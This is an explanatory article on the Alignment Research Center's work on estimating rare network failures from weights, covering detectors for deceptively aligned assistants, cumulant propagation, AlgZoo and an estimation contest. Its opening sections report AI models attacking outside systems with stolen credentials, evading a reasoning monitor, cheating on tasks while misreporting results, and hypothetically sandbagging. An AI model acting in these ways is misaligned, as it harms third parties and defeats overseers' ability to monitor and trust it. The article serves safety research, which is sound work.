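The detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful, and the proposal's author thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching each one might be enough. Suppose a deceptively aligned assistant attempts a catastrophe on one test input in a million, and the detector catches one attempt in a million. The detector then correctly flags one input in a trillion. If it wrongly flags a harmless assistant only once in 10^15 inputs, a good estimation method could tell the two assistants apart. But if it raises a false alarm once in a billion inputs, false alarms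 outnumber correct ones a thousand to one, and the two assistants are flagged at almost the same rate.

The plan fails completely if the assistant knows of catastrophic actions that the detector can never recognise. In a mild example from Anthropic's incidents, one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. People can be misled too. peralice at first took some correct reports of cheating for false alarms, because the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

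ARC proposes looking for the reason an action appears harmless. The action may be harmless, or the model may have chosen it to appear harmless, and ARC thinks the model's internals should differ between the two cases. ARC hasn't prioritized this work because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a useful detector.

### From one output to days of work

The thought experiment treats the assistant as a function that turns one description into one suggestion, but an AI agent can act for hours or days and respond to what happens. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second for 34 hours evaluates its network about six million times, and each evaluation depends on the earlier ones.

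A listener raised this objection with Hilton, the proposal's author, who agreed that a practical method would have to cover long sequences of outputs, including any programs the model runs along the way. Hilton thought this would probably not add much difficulty, since even for a single run of the network, the method must be able to handle the abstract concepts the network uses.

That reply seems too optimistic for agents that act in the outside world. Claude Mythos 5 could upload its package only because it found an email provider that the repository hadn't blocked, and it reached a security company's database with credentials from one of the systems that installed the package. To estimate the probability of such an attack, an algorithm would also need the probability of each possible response from other people's computers, which the model's weights don't contain. Hilton describes the full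 task as "kind of scarily ambitious", and ARC has gone back to much simpler networks for now.

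## Random and small trained networks: estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now studies simpler networks that either have random weights or solve small number puzzles. Nobody depends on these networks, but researchers can run them billions of times, so they can check whether a calculation from the weights estimates a network's behaviour better than running it does.

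### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC made sampling the standard its estimates have to meet. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some method can use a suitable explanation of the network to estimate the average output from the weights at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The conjecture covers failure probabilities because p is the average output of the test C.

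In the formal version, M is the architecture, θ the weights and x a random input. A second input, c, sets the context, or which question about the network the estimate should answer. G is the estimation method, π the explanation and ε the allowed error. For every M there is a G, and for every θ there is a π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε above zero:

- **Time:** G takes at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
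- **Error:** the average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average of M(c, x) over x)² is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of M(c, x).
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The method has to be as accurate as the average of 1/ε² sampled runs, using no more computation than those runs take. If ε is 0.01, that is about 10,000 runs.

ARC's first version had no c, which left a loophole because the explanation could just state the answer. Now the explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and a list of answers for every possible c would usually be too long.

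For rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement. Suppose the failure probability is one in a billion and the tester can do only a million runs. The average squared error of sampling is then 10^−15. A method that always answers zero is useless, yet its squared error is 10^−18, a thousand times smaller. ARC hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network, including those with almost no structure, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

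ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold, each of them true for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find a single flagged output. According to ARC, estimating the three factors would take about 3 million runs. Measuring each to within 10% would take about 100 million. But if the second and third conditions hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product of the three factors.

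### What "mechanistic" means

Roughly, a mechanistic method works from the network's structure and never relies on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. The network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would therefore give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic method counts only the inputs it has checked and returns 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. If the network does return 1 on every input, this estimate is far too low. ARC believes that a short explanation of the pattern must then exist, but the method can't use the pattern until someone provides that explanation.

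Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If the activations of two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic method must not assume that they also do so on other inputs. It can still use random numbers, for example to choose which inputs to check. The rule is strict because training selects weights that look good on the inputs people try, and may even select weights that deceive them.

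ARC's case that such a cautious method could keep up with sampling relies on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any discrepancy too large to be chance has a cause that can be explained. For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, when simple reasoning predicts 50%. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, and the method is given an explanation that includes this fact, it can get the exact answer by checking 1,024 inputs. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling the same number of inputs.

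ARC has a second version of the principle because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In this version, an algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside it, using a similar amount of computation. This would roughly double the developer's computing bill for training the network.

### Cumulant propagation, one layer at a time

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each unit receives the activations of all units in the previous layer. Every layer has a width of n units, and the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 2/n. The inputs are independent and standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The method estimates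 a particular network's average outputs from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

It works by cumulant propagation, an algorithm Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how several quantities are distributed. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Higher-order cumulants capture relations within larger groups. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But XYZ is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1. For Gaussian quantities, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

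The method carries the cumulants from the inputs to the outputs. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how. Its first two units receive the sums

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The cumulants of a weighted sum can be computed exactly from those of its parts. Here z₁ and z₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1 (for z₂, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1), and their covariance is 0.6.

Next comes ReLU, and only positive sums contribute to the average activation:

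average of ReLU(z) = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Sampling would take about 340,000 runs to estimate this number with a standard error of 0.001.

To find the covariance of the two activations, the method rewrites ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a series that begins 1, z, z² − 1. Under the standard bell curve, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages zero, so the method can calculate each coefficient separately:

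ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + further terms.

Every polynomial after the first averages zero, which leaves 0.399 as the mean. If two sums have correlation ρ, the covariance of their activations is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + further terms.

For ρ = 0.6, the first two terms give 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180. In later layers the sums have different means and variances, and the method recalculates the coefficients for each unit.

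Suppose a unit in the second layer receives u = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Its mean is 0. Each activation has a variance of 0.341, so the variance of u is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If u were Gaussian, the average of ReLU(u) would be 0.399 × √0.322, or about 0.23. The true average is about 0.18. The estimate is too high because both first-layer units are off on 35% of inputs, which makes u exactly zero far more often than a Gaussian variable would be. The third-order cumulant of u is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.21.

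Wu and colleagues choose a highest order, K, and treat all cumulants above it as zero, which is a form of the presumption of independence. Increasing K takes much more memory and computation. With n = 256 units per layer, the second-order table of cumulants has 65,536 entries, the third-order table 16.8 million and the fourth-order table 4.3 billion. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order table, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

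Ignoring the higher orders causes much less error in a wide random network than in the example. When a unit adds up 256 weakly related activations, the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. The typical correlation between two units is about 1/√256, or 1/16, so terms with higher powers of ρ quickly become negligible. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, so the terms for a single unit don't shrink in this way. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate each unit's variance and similar quantities separately, by expanding the powers of ReLU as well. When they left out this step and a smaller correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

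### When does it beat sampling?

One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer, and reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² runs. Sampling therefore costs about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest method costs about n/ε², which is n times less, under these conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can cover it.
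- The squared error to be reached is at most about 1/n², but not smaller than every power of 1/n.
- The error is an average over random weights, so the method may do worse on a particular network.

The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show which method is better at a given width. Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 units wide and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. The table shows how their faster versions performed at a width of 256 with the same number of arithmetic operations.

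| Hidden layers | Comparison with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of around 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Errors grow with depth because each layer adds new ones and passes on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n. If so, doubling the depth would raise this bound 16-fold for K = 4. Making the network wider would offset this increase, but in a narrow network, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

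The method often does worse than sampling when compute is measured in seconds instead of operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that has not been seriously optimised for the hardware.

In June 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these results. ARC admits that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants may use any technique, including sampling. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round used 32 layers of 256 units, with more than $150,000 in total prizes. That round limited computation to the equivalent of about 65,000 runs of the network.

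It is hard to tell what the best entries did. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites one contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than theirs and that nearly all of those were undocumented. Prizes for the best score give contestants a reason to keep their methods secret.

ARC has also found methods that compete with sampling on other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists three such problems, including estimating the share of true-false assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Counting those assignments exactly is #P-complete, but the estimate only has to be as good as sampling on average over random formulas.

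### Rare outputs of a random network

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, including the one with the threshold.

Such a probability is very sensitive to errors in the variance. If the threshold is five standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, overestimating the standard deviation by 5% more than triples the estimated probability.

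With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The method had a relative error of under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that, more than a thousand times as many. The method remained better than all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

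This result is better than any that the rare-token methods achieved on small language models, but the task is also much easier. The inputs follow a known formula, and a random network exceeds the threshold when many small effects happen to add up. A trained network might instead fail because of one specific combination of activations, which a nearly Gaussian description of the distribution could miss completely.

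### Training on the estimate

Developers could also use such estimates to change a network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score that is higher for worse outputs, on a set of examples. If a dangerous event has a probability of one in a billion and training uses 100 million examples, there is about a 90% chance that the event never occurs during training, in which case training affects it only by accident.

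Wu and colleagues propose mechanistic training, which estimates the average loss from the network's weights and then adjusts the weights to reduce that estimate. The estimate could account for a dangerous event even if the event never occurs in training. ARC hopes that mechanistic training would also work against deceptively aligned models.

In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, both with four hidden layers. Training on the estimate worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same amount of computation. They suspect the estimates became less accurate as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

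### AlgZoo

Even tiny trained networks are difficult for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). AlgZoo is ARC's collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that return the position of the second-largest number in a list drawn at random from a bell curve. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one by one and reuse the same weights at every step.

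The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC worked out why by dividing the plane of possible inputs into six wedges according to which units are on. In each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right whenever this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four of the wedges, any difference between a₀ and a₁ is in a harmless direction. In the remaining two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. These inputs take up a fraction 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. The calculation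 takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need about 1.3 million runs for an error of 10%.

ARC could also use this understanding to write a perfect network by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. The network calculates x₁ − x₀ and checks the sign.

A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Its inputs fall into more pieces, but some pieces are approximate mirror images of others, so ARC didn't have to analyse each separately. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, and it built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

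The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many pieces to check one by one. ARC found that five of the units keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out a recent one. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a 22-unit network that uses this idea for all ten numbers and is right 99% of the time.

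However, most of the other 11 units in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC hasn't worked out how they correspond to the units in the hand-built one. ARC also has no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions. Sampling can measure this network's failure probability to within 10% in about 2,000 runs, which takes almost no time. ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this network by deduction, and has posed this as a public challenge. Contestants can test a method by adding noise to the weights to create many altered networks, then averaging the method's error over them.

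A reader's comment on *Returning to ARC* describes a tool that calculates the network's accuracy from its weights as 95.3019%, the same value that sampling gives. Confirming that many digits with an independent sample would take tens of billions of runs, so the two figures may come from the same inputs. The challenge also requires comparing the error with the amount of computation, which the comment doesn't do.

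### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation starts from a bell curve and adds the simplest corrections. With random weights, these are almost always the largest. Training can make one high-order relation matter more than all the simple ones, for example if a unit turns on only when ten other units are on together. A layer of 256 units contains about 3 × 10^17 groups of ten, far too many to track.

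ARC's proposed solution is to give the method advice about which relations to track, and to update this advice after every training step. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction. The results for random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice when the weights change. ARC doesn't have such a rule yet and expects this step to be much harder than the base case.

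The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. If a layer consisted of a simple learned pattern plus noise, for instance, the method could treat the pattern exactly and use cumulants for the noise. This description would be a compressed version of the weights. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the training algorithm and the random numbers used in training completely describe its network. But computing the weights from this description takes the whole training run, so ARC might also need longer descriptions that are faster to use. ARC doesn't think the idea quite works in its present form, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The method might then need a compressed version of the scrambled weights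 instead of the original ones.

Cryptography is also why ARC wants to follow a network's training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If somebody did this to a network, studying the finished weights would not help. But an algorithm that had followed the training could have recorded each piece of structure as it formed.

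So far, ARC has tried this on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained. In 2025 it reported that the explanation was large enough to hold the tables of coefficients needed to calculate the cumulants of the output. The calculation involves an infinite sum over combinations of these tables, and ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate this sum.

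Real inputs add a difficulty, because no formula describes what people type into a chat model. Winer accepts that facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with homework, have to come from samples, but the method can still combine those samples with deduction. Suppose an input is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be near zero, and we want the average of its ReLU. Estimating the mean from samples and then calculating the average with a formula takes about a quarter fewer samples than averaging the ReLU values directly. For a chat model, the hard part would be separating facts about the users from facts about the network. If we treated "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the world, the estimate would miss the failures it is supposed to catch.

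### The odds

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives the organisation roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to real-world data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

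Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour, and Christiano puts this at "less than 50-50". The main evidence for the second bet comes from mathematics, where people have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and usually managed to explain them by hand too. But those patterns were simple enough for a person to notice, and there may be no similar record of explaining the patterns that training finds.

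Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program, even one no human could read, should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games. If the program had learned to lose on purpose in certain situations, the predicted chance of winning would fall there, even though the explanation would not include a motive. Similarly, an explanation of an AI could be used to estimate the probability that an investigation of its actions would find something badly wrong. Christiano concedes that this fails if the AI can deceive the investigators too.

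A method can satisfy the matching sampling principle without finding a rare failing input, because an estimate of zero is enough where sampling would find nothing. One critic therefore seems mistaken in calling the programme a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The objection would be stronger against the hope of detecting every rare failure, which goes well beyond the principle.

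Another critic doubted that a network's computation contains the information needed to judge whether an action serves people, since that depends on what they wanted, what they knew and what happens afterwards, and much of this isn't in the weights. Christiano answered that ARC is currently working only on precisely defined quantities, and that its ideas for the rest are "far from a complete story". For a failure probability, the objection means that someone still has to supply the test C, as with every other method. A third reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how an AI does something could also help people build more efficient AI.

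Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that, if the programme is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the overview from June 2026, which is still the latest research post on ARC's blog, Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".
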